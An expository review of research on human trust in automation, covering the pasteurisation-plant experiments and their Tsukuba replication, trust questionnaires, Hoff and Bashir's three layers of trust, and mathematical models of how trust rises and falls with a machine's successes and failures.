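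Muir and Moray's experiments tested several of these ideas on a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (Jieun Lee, 2020) describes a version rebuilt at the University of Tsukuba to repeat the experiments. A pump moves raw milk from a vat to a heater, and the operator tries to pasteurise as much of it as possible. Milk heated to between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius counts as pasteurised. Cooler milk returns to the vat, and hotter milk burns and goes to waste. The operator adjusts the heater by hand, but can either set the pump's rate or leave it to an automatic controller.

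In the Tsukuba version, the experimenters set the pump to respond exactly as requested, deliver 10% more than requested, or vary randomly around the requested rate with a standard deviation of 2%. The display of the pump's rate could also be accurate, 10% too high or randomly wrong. Participants worked with all nine combinations and rated the pump after each run.

Muir and Moray found that operators' trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. Any sign of incompetence reduced their trust, even if it had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large, constant one.

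This can be reasonable, as an example from the Tsukuba version shows. Suppose an operator wants a flow of 20 litres per second. With the constant fault, a request for 20 produces 22, but an operator who has worked out the error can request 18.2 and get almost exactly 20. With the random fault, about 95% of the flows fall between 19.2 and 20.8, and the operator can't remove this variation by changing the request. The constant fault therefore causes larger errors only until the operator learns to correct for it. Lee and See argue that, in general, trust can develop despite systematic faults if the operator can find a way to control them.

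This advantage depends on the operator discovering the pattern, which the Tsukuba participants seem not to have done. Nine of the 12 noticed errors but could not say how the errors differed. On the experiment's 100-point scale, average trust was 80.3 when the pump responded exactly, 76.3 with the constant fault and 80.3 with the random one, but the differences were not statistically significant. Participants also produced less with the constant fault than with the random one, scoring 90.8% against 95.1%, which suggests that they were not fully correcting for it.

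Errors in the display had a clearer effect. Average trust was 83.0 with an accurate display, 79.0 with a constant error and 74.9 with a random error, and the difference between the accurate and random displays was statistically significant. The Tsukuba results therefore agree only partly with the original finding. A constant fault is predictable in principle, but people benefit from this only when they recognise that the fault is constant.

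### Which ground came first

Muir and Moray tested whether trust in a machine develops in the order of Rempel's stages, from predictability to dependability to faith. They compared operators' ratings of these three qualities with their overall trust at different points in their experience. They found the reverse order, with faith the best statistical predictor of trust at the start, followed later by dependability and then predictability.

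Lee and See attribute the reversal to operators starting with a description of the automation's purpose but little record of its performance. In this view, people use evidence of performance, process and purpose as it becomes available, so trust does not have to pass through them as stages. Lee and See compare the operators with members of temporary groups, who must trust each other before they have any record to judge by.

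However, in the questionnaire that Jieun Lee adapted from Muir and Moray, the question about faith was whether the pump would cope with other states of the system in the future. Someone could answer yes purely because they thought the pump was well made. The finding is therefore good evidence that people can trust a machine before they have much experience of it, but weak evidence that they begin by thinking it is benevolent.

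In the first Tsukuba experiment, dependability rather than faith was the best predictor of overall trust at all four points analysed, from participants' first use of the automatic pump to the main experiment. On its own, dependability accounted for between 86% and 92% of the variation in trust, compared with 42% to 83% for predictability and 26% to 69% for faith. Jieun Lee recruited 12 male students and excluded three who had crashed the plant by failing to keep the right volume of milk in the vat, which left nine in the analysis.

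The result probably reveals less about the basis of trust than these percentages suggest. Participants rated dependability by answering "To what extent can you count on the pump to do its job?" and overall trust by answering to what extent they trusted the pump. These questions are nearly the same, so the answers would be expected to correlate closely. At two of the four points, ratings of predictability and dependability were also too closely related for the analysis to separate their effects reliably. However, similar wording can't be the whole explanation if Muir and Moray used much the same questions and found that faith came first.

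*Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021), the published account, also reports that faith was not the best predictor. The same five researchers then ran two more experiments with the plant, one of which used engineering students, as the original study had. *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* (Long, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports that dependability was the best predictor at first, while predictability and faith became important later. The thesis also includes a driving simulator experiment in which dependability came first. There is therefore stronger evidence that dependability is the best predictor at the start than that it remains so throughout.

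Several differences might explain why the results changed. Participants in the first Tsukuba experiment used the automatic pump about 64% of the time, compared with about 12% in the original. Jieun Lee suggests that people have become more used to automation since the 1980s, when Muir and Moray collected their data, but adds that the participants may have found manual control too difficult. Cultural differences and the plant's default settings could also have mattered. There were too few participants to separate these explanations.

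The replications raise a problem for Lee and See's explanation of the original result. The Tsukuba participants also began with a detailed manual, so a description of the system does not guarantee that faith will come first. But the broader idea that trust depends on the available information is still plausible. In the thesis's last experiment, with engineering students, faith became the best predictor when participants understood how all the plant's subsystems worked. This makes sense because "faith" meant confidence about future conditions, and someone who understands a mechanism has a reason to expect it to work in conditions they have not yet seen.

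### Are the grounds separate in people's minds?

Ratings that John Lee and Moray collected in 1992 give some evidence that people distinguish competence, predictability and benevolence, as researchers can, rather than forming only a general impression of whether something is good. Participants rated a system's performance, process and purpose separately. Changes in how well the system worked were most strongly related to the performance ratings, while the presence or absence of a fault most affected the process ratings.

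The distinctions were much less clear in the first Tsukuba experiment. Participants rated the pump's competence (whether it delivered the requested flow) and its responsibility (whether it did the job it was designed to do). The correlation between the two ratings ranged from 0.64 to 0.97, depending on the combination of faults. Muir and Moray had found that competence predicted trust better, but in Tsukuba responsibility did so in eight of the nine combinations. This reversal may mean little because the ratings were so closely related. The question about responsibility also had almost nothing to do with Barber's fiduciary responsibility, because it didn't cover whose interests the pump served.

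Most researchers measure trust with questionnaires that were not built around the three grounds. The most widely used is the scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. Its 12 statements, seven expressing trust and five expressing distrust, cover reliability, integrity and general confidence. Jian and colleagues found an almost perfect negative correlation between trust and distrust, so they treated the two as opposite ends of one dimension.

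Later researchers tested this using factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of answers that rise and fall together. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, showed 1,485 people videos of a chatbot and a self-driving car. Each participant saw one behave well and the other badly. The chatbot answered simple questions rightly or wrongly, and the car drove safely or seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. Two factors fitted the participants' answers better than one, though still imperfectly. An index of misfit that should be below 0.06 fell from 0.157 to 0.103. The two factors were trust and distrust, with no separate factor for performance, process or purpose.

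This does not show that people ignore the difference between competence and benevolence, because participants had little reason to rate the system's ability and intentions differently. The bad chatbot and the bad car both failed at their tasks, and neither worked for someone else against its user. The two factors may also be partly a product of the wording, since one consists of the positive statements and the other of the negative ones. In *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, a review of trust questionnaires, Razin and Feigh (2023) advise caution about factors that divide this way. However, Scharowski and colleagues found that trust and distrust also differed in how strongly they were related to positive and negative feelings, which is some evidence that the wording does not fully explain the two factors.

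*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 270 people were given descriptions of AI systems that performed well or badly, and another 270 were given descriptions of systems with high or low integrity. Integrity here meant operating fairly and in line with the user's goals, so it included much of what Mayer and his co-authors call benevolence. Scores on the Jian scale were lower for the worse system in every comparison, by 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations for performance and 1.5 to 2.5 for integrity. The scale therefore responds to both performance and integrity, but a low total score does not show which one is the problem.

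McGrath and colleagues also produced a three-statement version, which covers whether people are confident in the AI assistant, find it reliable and can trust it. None of the statements about integrity ranked among the strongest, and the researchers took this as a sign that an assistant's performance matters most to users. That conclusion goes too far, because they selected statements partly for their correlation with the total score, which favours general statements such as "I can trust the AI assistant" whatever that trust is based on. Trust scores on the short version were still lower when an assistant had low integrity, even though none of the three statements mentions integrity.

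A scale by Chancey and colleagues (2017) instead has separate questions about performance, process and purpose. A 2024 analysis in *Human Factors* compared it with the Jian scale and found the two only weakly related. It also found three distinct factors in the Chancey scale, matching its three sets of questions. This supports the idea that people can tell these grounds for trust apart when a questionnaire covers them separately. But as Razin and Feigh point out, similarly worded questions also tend to cluster, so a questionnaire written in three parts is likely to produce three factors.

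When two scales meant to measure trust are only weakly related, their results are hard to combine. Explanations might increase trust on one scale but not on the other, even though the two results don't conflict. Razin and Feigh found that such problems are widespread. Among 173 experimental works, they identified 62 different questionnaires. About a third of the works used a questionnaire that the researchers had developed themselves, and about one in eight relied on a single question. Only 17% of the studies using a single-factor questionnaire reported testing both its reliability and its validity, compared with 54% of those using a questionnaire with several factors.

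Razin and Feigh nevertheless argued that researchers are converging on a common model under different names. They sorted the factors in the better-tested questionnaires into ten groups, including general attitudes, such as faith in technology, that people hold before they encounter a particular system. The sorting shows that many questionnaires cover similar subjects, but it can't establish that people keep those subjects apart when they decide whether to trust a system.

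To test whether people judge competence and benevolence separately, an experimenter would need to vary the two independently. Each participant would use an assistant that was either competent or incompetent and that served either the participant or a seller. If people judge the two separately, discovering the seller's influence should lower their ratings of benevolence but leave their ratings of competence mostly unchanged. If they form one general impression, both ratings should fall. McGrath and colleagues varied performance and integrity in different groups of people and recorded a single trust score, so their results are compatible with either possibility.

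## Dispositional, situational and learned trust

Two people who know the same facts about a machine can trust it to different degrees, and one person may trust it more on a quiet morning than on a hectic evening. Hoff and Bashir built their model to explain such differences. They reviewed experiments on trust and sorted the factors that affected it into three layers.

*Trust Calibration in IDEs* (2024), a paper on AI tools for programmers, traces the three layers to an earlier account by Marsh and Dibben. So although the experiments show which factors matter, they are weaker evidence that trust divides naturally into these three parts.

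An example is a driver about to try adaptive cruise control for the first time. The system holds a set speed and keeps a safe distance from the car ahead, but its sensors have limits, so the driver sometimes has to take over.

### Dispositional trust

Hoff and Bashir's model links a person's lasting tendency to trust automation, also called the propensity to trust, to culture, age, gender and personality. People have this tendency before they learn about a particular system.

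*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) collects findings on culture, age, gender and personality. Mexican citizens were more likely than US citizens to trust automated decision aids. Older adults were less swayed by a picture of a human expert in the interface, and their trust in decision aids tended to be better calibrated. Women and men responded differently to flattery from automation. Extraverts were more likely to trust, and people with neurotic personalities less likely. The findings on age and gender are partly about responses to specific cues, so they don't show that one group generally trusts machines more.

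Dispositional trust seems to matter most when people know little about the agent. *Trusting Robocop* cites research linking dispositional trust and extraversion to trust in automation, particularly early in the interaction. The influence of dispositional trust may last longer, however. In *Do you still trust me?* (2020), Gibson, Alarcon and colleagues had 49 students lend real money to a partner, either a person or a small humanoid robot, who ran through a virtual maze to earn more. The partner promised to return the loan and half the earnings, kept this promise for three rounds and then broke it for two. Students' dispositional trust predicted how their trust in the partner changed over the rounds. But the questionnaires measured a tendency to trust people, which may differ from the tendency to trust machines.

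### Situational trust

*Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* (2024) lists task difficulty, workload and risk among the external factors in Hoff and Bashir's situational layer, and self-confidence, expertise and mood among the internal ones. The driver might trust the cruise control on an empty motorway but not in heavy traffic, or trust it less than usual after an upsetting phone call.

In an experiment reported in *More Than a Feeling* (Miller, Kraus and colleagues, 2021), a humanoid household robot approached participants twice, and they indicated how much they trusted it and how close they were comfortable letting it come. Their anxiety at the time, an internal factor, helped explain the relationship between their propensity to trust automation and their initial trust in the robot. A lasting tendency may therefore affect trust partly through how a person feels in the moment.

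Evidence on external factors often concerns reliance, which makes it harder to interpret. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, asked participants to detect hostile ships at four levels of difficulty. Their use of the automation differed between the easiest and hardest levels. Patton measured trust only at the end, so the experiment can't show whether difficulty changed participants' trust or only their use of the automation.

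Models of trust also tend to treat context as variation within one field, such as different road conditions. Pak and colleagues (2017), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, point out that this does not show whether the field itself affects trust. The same person might trust automation differently in a car and in a hospital, even when the risk and workload are similar.

### Learned trust

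Hoff and Bashir divide learned trust into initial learned trust, which a person has before using the system, and dynamic learned trust, which develops during use.

The driver's initial learned trust might come from the manual, a friend's recommendation or experience with a similar car. *Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures* (Ayoub, Avetisian and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which people had lower initial trust in automated vehicles if they perceived more risk, and higher trust if they found the vehicles more useful. According to *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022), a good reputation can also raise initial trust, while experts in the task being automated may start with less.

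An on-road study by Beggiato and colleagues, described in *Trust in automated vehicles* (Walker, Forster and colleagues, 2023), tracked dynamic learned trust in fifteen drivers who had never used adaptive cruise control. They read the relevant part of the owner's manual, then drove the same route ten times over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. They tended to forget limits that the manual described but they never encountered, so a driver whose trust had stabilised did not necessarily remember when the system might fail.

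Suppose the driver in the example switches off the cruise control in heavy rain on the seventh trip. The driver may dislike handing control to machines (dispositional), feel tense because the road is slippery (situational), remember a warning in the manual (initial learned) or have seen the system brake late in the rain the week before (dynamic learned). The action is the same in each case, but only the last two reasons are based on information about this system.

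### How the layers fit with the three grounds

Evidence about performance, process or purpose can reach the driver before or during use. The driver might read in the manual that the system is meant for comfort and not for emergencies. This is evidence about purpose, and it affects initial learned trust. Late braking is evidence about performance and affects dynamic learned trust. A person's disposition can affect how they judge all three grounds. For example, someone inclined to trust machines may interpret the same braking more generously.

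Karg, Jäger and Asprion (2026), in *Trust in AI Revisited*, surveyed 97 employees of a Swiss bank about ChatGPT. Employees whose propensity to trust technology was one standard deviation higher rated ChatGPT's performance 0.56 standard deviations higher on average, its process 0.33 higher and its purpose 0.35 higher. Propensity also predicted trust in ChatGPT after accounting for these three ratings, with a coefficient of 0.34.

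This is consistent with disposition affecting how people judge a system, but a single survey can't show which causes which. Good experiences with ChatGPT might also make someone report more trust in technology generally. The researchers also acknowledge that their model did not fit the data well.

The bank survey repeated an earlier one with 105 students, in which perceived performance was the strongest predictor of trust, with a coefficient of 0.38. Among the bank employees, the coefficient was 0.22 and not statistically significant. Karg and colleagues suggest that the employees had less experience on which to judge ChatGPT's performance, because the bank did not use it for work. However, the employees' estimate was imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval, from −0.03 to 0.48, includes the students' result, so the two groups may not differ.

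Other evidence suggests that the influence of disposition depends on the system. McGrath and colleagues found that when descriptions of AI applications varied in the integrity they attributed to the system, people's tendency to trust machines was related to their trust in every application. When the descriptions varied in performance, the relationship was consistent only for systems that performed well. Disposition may matter less when a system shows clear signs of failure.

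*Who Gets More Trust—AI or Humans, and Why?* (2026) compares embodied AI, which has a physical form, with disembodied AI. In its Chinese sample, trust propensity played a statistically significant part in explaining trust in embodied AI but not in disembodied AI. Both effects were small (−0.03 and −0.01), and the difference in significance does not establish that the effects themselves differ. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that findings about robots also apply to chatbots.

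### Self-confidence and the decision to take over

Self-confidence belongs to the situational layer because it can change with the task and the day. Lee and Moray (1994), whom Pak and colleagues also cite, found that people tend to use automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in themselves, and to do the task by hand when it does not.

Suppose the driver rates their trust in the cruise control at 70 out of 100 and their confidence in keeping a safe distance themselves at 80. Trust minus self-confidence is −10, so they drive manually. After a night shift, their self-confidence falls to 60 and the difference becomes +10, so they switch the system on even though their trust in it is still 70.

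The rule leads to good decisions only if both judgements are accurate enough. Someone who correctly believes that an assistant is right 77% of the time, but wrongly believes that they themselves are right 85% of the time, will reject its help. If they are actually right only 55% of the time, their accuracy will be 22 percentage points lower than if they had relied on the assistant. This is disuse, even though their trust in the assistant is perfectly calibrated. Feedback on their own answers might help, but more information about the assistant wouldn't.

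Patton tested the rule in a simulated warehouse. Participants used the automation more when their trust was higher and their self-confidence lower. Making the task harder changed neither their use of the automation nor their self-confidence, so the experiment could not show whether difficulty affects reliance by making people doubt themselves. In a later experiment, perceived workload and changes in the difference between trust and self-confidence both influenced use.

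*Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* cites research linking people's confidence in their ability to use automation to greater trust in automated systems and greater willingness to use them. A driver who feels skilled at driving may leave the cruise control off, while one who feels skilled at operating its controls may be keener to use it. In a questionnaire, asking people only whether they feel "confident" could mix up these opposite tendencies.

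### When trust predicts reliance

Hoff and Bashir also identified conditions that strengthen or weaken the relationship between trust and reliance. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both and found that the average correlation across people was "quite low", so people with more trust in automation do not necessarily rely on it more. The relationship could still be closer within one person, who may rely on a system more as their own trust in it grows.

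For trust to predict reliance, people must have a real choice. If an employer requires every driver to use cruise control, drivers will use it whether or not they trust it, so trust can't predict who uses it. Chancey, Handley and colleagues propose in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* that trust explains people's reliance only when they face a clear choice and relying on the system involves some risk. The need for risk follows from Lee and See's definition of trust.

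Workload can also weaken the link between trust and reliance. According to *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels*, operators with a very high workload are likely to rely on an automated assistant even if they don't trust it, because they may have no time to do the task themselves. Uncertainty seems to strengthen this link. Gibson and colleagues cite research in which people were more likely to use automation they trusted, and less likely to monitor it, especially under uncertain conditions.

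Reliance is harder to predict when people have more than one adviser. In an X-ray screening experiment, *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, participants received advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person at the same time. Among those who relied on advice, participants who liked the aid more than the person came to rely on it more during the first half of the task. Later in the task, neither relative liking nor relative trust was significantly related to reliance. Many participants also rejected advice from both, which a comparison of the two advisers does not capture.

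A single trust score may also hide differences between kinds of reliance. A person can rely on a warning system by acting on its alarms or by assuming all is well when it is silent. Patton cites evidence that frequent false alarms make people slower to respond to alarms, while missed events make them less willing to rely on silence. Chancey and colleagues suggest that people form separate kinds of trust in signals and in their absence. Someone who ignores the alarms but feels safe when the system is quiet might therefore give it a middling overall score.

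### How large are the effects?

Meta-analyses combine the results of many studies to estimate roughly how strongly different factors affect trust. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (Schaefer and colleagues, 2016) combined 164 comparisons between conditions from 30 studies and 63 correlations from 16 studies. Hancock and colleagues (2021) later analysed research on trust in robots, covering 142 studies with 7,458 participants according to *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026).

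In the table, g is the difference between conditions in standard deviations and r is a correlation.

| Source of the difference | Schaefer and colleagues, g | Schaefer and colleagues, r | Hancock and colleagues, r |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.22 for characteristics, 0.27 for ability |
| The machine | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.45 for attributes, 0.60 for performance |

Trust correlates much more strongly with characteristics of the machine than with those of the person. Squaring the correlations gives the share of variation in trust associated with each factor, which is about 36% for a robot's performance in the later analysis but only 5% for personal characteristics such as propensity to trust. In Schaefer and colleagues' comparisons between conditions, however, the person and the machine had almost equal effects.

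The share of trust that comes from each source is not fixed, because a factor's measured effect depends on how much that factor varies in the study. Comparing systems that are 60% and 99% reliable will probably show a larger difference in trust than comparing systems that are 85% and 90% reliable. Personality may show little effect in a group of similar students because their personalities vary less than those of the wider population.

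Schaefer and colleagues' categories don't match Hoff and Bashir's layers either. Mood and self-confidence are characteristics of the person, but the three-layer model places them under situational trust, so the effect of "the person" is not the effect of disposition alone. Schaefer and colleagues also found too few results on environmental factors to calculate an effect, so their analysis provides little evidence about the external half of the situational layer.

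In *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Kaplan and colleagues (2023) analysed 65 articles on AI, including chatbots, robots and automated vehicles. They found that factors related to the person, the AI and the context all significantly predicted trust. Some of these factors had no bearing on how well the AI performed.

A strong effect of performance on trust suggests good resolution, but not necessarily good calibration. Kaplan and colleagues write that their results will help designers raise or lower trust as required, but a designer would first need to know whether users trust the system too much or too little.

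### The boundary between situational and learned trust

Walker and colleagues find Hoff and Bashir's model valuable but criticise it for not clearly separating situational from learned trust. Situational trust concerns specific events, and dynamic learned trust develops through those events. When the driver sees the cruise control brake late in the rain, the event affects their trust in that situation and also teaches them about the system. Researchers who interpret the terms differently, or use them interchangeably, can seem to disagree when they have measured different things.

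*Neural Correlates of Trust in Automation* notes that the layers of trust are not completely separable and that some studies vary situational and learned factors together, for example by changing a system's reliability over time. Miller and colleagues found support for distinguishing dispositional, initial learned and dynamic learned trust, but they did not include situational trust in the comparison.

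Walker and colleagues propose dividing the development of trust into two phases, separated by the first use of the system. Expectations come before first use and include dispositional and initial learned trust. Calibration, the process of adjusting trust, comes afterwards and includes situational and dynamic learned trust. In their framework, the driver starts with a mental model of how the car behaves, based on personality, the media and other people. This model shapes the driver's initial trust, which in turn affects whether the driver relies on the system in a particular situation. The driver then observes what the car does, judges whether relying on it was appropriate and adjusts the model.

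The new boundary is easier to apply, because a researcher can observe when someone first uses a system. It also suits the cruise control study, in which drivers read the manual and then learned by driving. But grouping situational and dynamic learned trust together makes it easier to overlook why someone's trust has changed. If a driver distrusts the cruise control in rain because it has braked late in rain before, their caution is based on evidence and should continue. Distrust caused by tiredness and anxiety may disappear after a night's sleep, even though the driver has learned nothing new about the car.

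Disposition may also still matter after people start using an agent. In the lending experiment by Gibson and colleagues, it predicted changes in trust even after participants had seen how their partner behaved, although they cite earlier work on automation in which its influence disappeared after extended exposure. Walker and colleagues' division is therefore more useful for describing when people acquire information than for separating the causes of their trust.

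## How trust changes with experience

What people have already learned about a machine affects how they use it, which in turn affects what they learn next. For example, a driver who switches off the cruise control after it brakes late does not find out whether it would have braked properly the next time.

### The feedback loop

Lee and See describe trust and reliance as a closed loop. Someone who trusts an automatic controller uses it, sees how it works and, if it works well, comes to trust it more. Someone who distrusts the controller leaves it off and learns little more about it, so they have no reason to trust it more even if an engineer has since repaired it. Two operators who start with almost the same level of trust can therefore end up with very different levels, because a slight difference leads one to switch the controller on and the other to work by hand. This may be why operators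 in some experiments settled into fully automatic or fully manual control.

Distrust is harder to correct when people can't see how a machine performs without relying on it. An operator can compare a display that highlights possible targets with the raw image without ever acting on the highlights. But an operator who runs a pump by hand can't see how the automatic controller would have run it. Lee and See suggest this as one reason trust didn't fully recover in an early experiment when the automation improved.

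People have other ways to get evidence. Operators sometimes switch automation on to find out what it does, accepting worse results for a while. They also listen to each other. In a 1995 experiment by Bliss and colleagues, false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, but gossip that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted this effect.

Operators check a machine less often when they trust it highly, so they miss some of its faults. Unnoticed faults don't lower trust, so trust can keep growing while the machine is failing. On the Royal Majesty, for example, the officers' hourly plots seemed to confirm some thirty times that the ship was on course while it was drifting off.

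### Lee and Moray's experiments

John Lee and Neville Moray were among the first to track trust as it changed. In their 1992 experiment, participants ran a simulated juice pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could control by hand or leave on automatic. They completed 60 trials over three days, the first ten for training, and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each. On trials 26 and 40 a pump failed to respond accurately. According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), trust rose slightly while the pump was reliable and fell substantially after each fault.

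After a temporary fault, operators' trust fell and then recovered, both gradually. When a fault persisted, trust kept falling until operators understood what was wrong and learned to work around it.

A simple regression, which predicts trust from the plant's current performance and any current fault, can't reproduce these delays. Lee and Moray therefore added the recent past. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, give the resulting equation, which is equivalent to:

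T(t) = φ₁T(t−1) + A₁[P(t) + φ₂P(t−1)] + A₂[F(t) + φ₃F(t−1)] + a(t)

- T(t) is trust on trial t, and T(t−1) is trust on the trial before.
- P is the plant's performance, measured as output divided by input.
- F records whether a fault occurred.
- A₁ and A₂ are the weights of performance and faults. A₂ is negative if faults lower trust.
- φ₁ is the share of the previous trial's trust that carries over, while φ₂ and φ₃ adjust the influence of the previous trial's performance and faults.
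- a(t) is random variation.

Suppose φ₁ is 0.6 and φ₃ is zero. A fault that immediately lowers trust by 2 points still lowers it by 1.2 points one trial later, 0.72 after two trials and 0.43 after three. The effect shrinks by 40% with each trial.

In 1994 Lee and Moray modelled reliance with a time-series equation of this kind, which accounted for 60% to 86% of the variation in operators' use of automatic control. The fit is impressive, although behaviour that changes slowly is always fairly easy to predict from its recent past.

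Rodriguez and colleagues object that the equation gives no reason why these influences should simply add up, and that it applies only where researchers can measure performance and faults as in the original plant. A later model by Gao and Lee (2006) is more general:

T(n) = (1 − s)T(n−1) + s × B(n) + random variation

B(n) is the person's current belief about what the automation can do, and s is how far trust moves towards that belief each time. Gao and Lee used the same equation for self-confidence, and defined the preference for automation as trust minus self-confidence. When people take over from the automation therefore depends on their earlier trust and self-confidence as well as their current beliefs.

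### An illustrative version

A simpler model of the same kind shows what these equations imply. The numbers are illustrative and come from no experiment. Trust runs from 0 to 1, moving 20% of the way to 1 after a success and 40% of the way to 0 after a failure:

- After a success: new trust = old trust + 0.2 × (1 − old trust)
- After a failure: new trust = 0.6 × old trust

A person's trust that starts at 0.50 rises to 0.84 after five successes. One failure cuts it back to 0.50, and five more successes restore it to 0.84.

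Trust also affects whether a user gains more experience with an assistant. Suppose an assistant is right 90% of the time, and a user consults it only while their trust in it is above 0.45, which is how confident they are of doing the task alone. A failure on any of the first four uses lowers trust below 0.45. Even after three successes, a failure lowers it from 0.744 to 0.446. The user then stops consulting the assistant and has no reason to return. About 34% of users (1 − 0.9⁴) would abandon it this way, although it is right twice as often as they expect to be on their own.

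Users who carry on regardless would see their trust fluctuate around a long-run average. For an assistant that succeeds a share p of the time, that average is

0.2p ÷ [0.2p + 0.4(1 − p)]

which is 0.82 when p is 0.9. If we read trust as an estimate of accuracy, these users slightly undertrust the assistant, because they give failures extra weight. But this assumes that they notice every failure. If they notice only one in four and mistake the rest for successes, the average rises to 0.95, above the assistant's true accuracy. The same person could undertrust an assistant whose mistakes are obvious and overtrust an equally accurate one whose mistakes are hard to see.

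### Counting successes and failures

The main alternative treats trust as an estimate of how often the machine succeeds and updates it by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. In the usual version, called the beta-binomial model, a person starts as if they had already seen a certain number of successes and failures, then adds each new outcome to the count:

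estimate = imagined and observed successes ÷ all imagined and observed outcomes

The imagined outcomes represent prior expectations. A person who starts with nine imagined successes and one failure expects the machine to succeed 90% of the time. A person who starts with 90 and 10 expects the same but will change their mind far more slowly.

The table compares this counting model, starting from one imagined success and one imagined failure, with the illustrative model above.

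| Experience so far | 20%/40% steps | Counting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Five successes | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Five successes, then a failure | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| A failure, then five successes | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Five successes, a failure, five successes | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The order of events makes no difference in the counting model, but in the step model a recent failure matters much more than an old one. After 100 successes, a failure lowers trust only from 0.99 to 0.98 in the counting model, but from almost 1 to 0.60 in the step model. The counting model therefore predicts that experienced users will hardly react to an isolated fault, while the step model predicts that they will react at least as strongly as beginners.

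Giving failures more weight lowers the estimate but does not make it depend on the order of outcomes. If each failure counts as three, the estimate after five successes and one failure is 0.60 rather than 0.75, whether the failure comes first or last. Yang and colleagues mention a model that represents trust with a beta distribution and accounts for both the stronger effect of failures and the tendency of trust to stabilize with repeated use.

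Counting all past successes and failures equally is the better way to learn about a machine that never changes, because old evidence is as good as new. It is sensible to give older evidence less weight when the machine runs software that its makers update every month.

When people estimate how reliable automation is, they mostly seem to give recent outcomes more weight rather than count all outcomes equally. In three experiments with a simulated ship-classification task, 240 students saw automated advice and judged, after each case, how likely the automation was to be right next time. The best-fitting rule used two running averages, one that updated quickly and one that updated slowly, and relied on the fast one when the two diverged sharply. Among students whose answers clearly favoured one rule, plain counting fitted best for at most 9% in any condition. The automation's reliability changed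 without warning in seven of the eight conditions, which favours rules that discount older outcomes. However, the two-average rule also fitted best in the condition where reliability stayed at 75%. Some students' estimates showed no sign of learning.

### Do failures count for more than successes?

The most detailed evidence comes from an experiment by Yang and colleagues. Their 75 participants studied a series of pictures, then tried to recognise them in 40 pairs. For each pair, they chose a picture, saw an automated aid's recommendation, made a final choice and learned whether it was right. They then rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time.

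| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

In trials that differed only in whether the advice was right, bad advice lowered trust by 2.6 to 3.1 times as much as good advice raised it. Researchers often call this a negativity bias, but the asymmetry alone doesn't show bias. Much of it could be ordinary learning about an aid that is usually right. Someone who expects an aid to be right 70% of the time learns little from a success and more from a failure. If they moved their estimate the same fraction of the way towards 100% after a success as towards 0% after a failure, the failure would move it 70 ÷ 30, or 2.3, times as far.

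The final trust ratings are better evidence that failures carried extra weight. They averaged 56.6, 73.8 and 81.6 for the aids that were 70%, 80% and 90% reliable, each below the aid's actual accuracy. This evidence is still only suggestive, because a trust rating is not a forecast of accuracy and 40 trials may have been too few for trust to settle.

Participants who began with the right answer lost more trust after bad advice when their final answer was wrong (5.0 points) than when it was right (3.7 points). Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, since the advice was equally wrong in both cases. But the study did not assign participants to these outcomes. Those who gave up a right answer to follow the aid may have trusted it more at that moment, and so had more trust to lose.

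Good advice earned more trust from people who had been wrong on their own than from people who had been right. A reasonable explanation is that advice adds little to what a person could already do when it only repeats their correct answer.

*Trust Dynamics and Verbal Assurances in Human Robot Physical Collaboration* reports a similar pattern among people who worked with a robot on a series of five batteries. When the robot was always reliable, trust rose over the series, but the only significant gain between consecutive batteries came after the first. When it was always unreliable, trust fell significantly at most steps. However, trust in the reliable robot was already fairly high after one battery, so it had less room to rise than to fall.

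### First impressions

In some experiments, people's early experience with a machine has affected their trust more than recent experience. Lee and See cite work by Fox and Boehm-Davis (1998) in which an unreliable start led to lower trust and reliance even after the system had improved, while trust held up better when reliability started high and then declined.

In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, 2024), people judged which colour dominated an image over 300 trials, with help from an automated aid. One group's aid went from 100% reliable to 50%, and their trust started high and then fell. Another group's aid improved from 50% to 100%, yet their trust also fell. In a second experiment, the aid improved from 70% to 100%, and trust rose.

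With two colours to choose from, an aid that is right half the time is no better than a coin toss, so distrusting it at first is reasonable. It is harder to explain why trust kept falling as the aid improved, because both the step model and the counting model predict that trust will rise as the aid's record gets better. Perhaps people who had dismissed the aid stopped paying attention to it, which would be an example of the feedback loop even though the advice was still on the screen.

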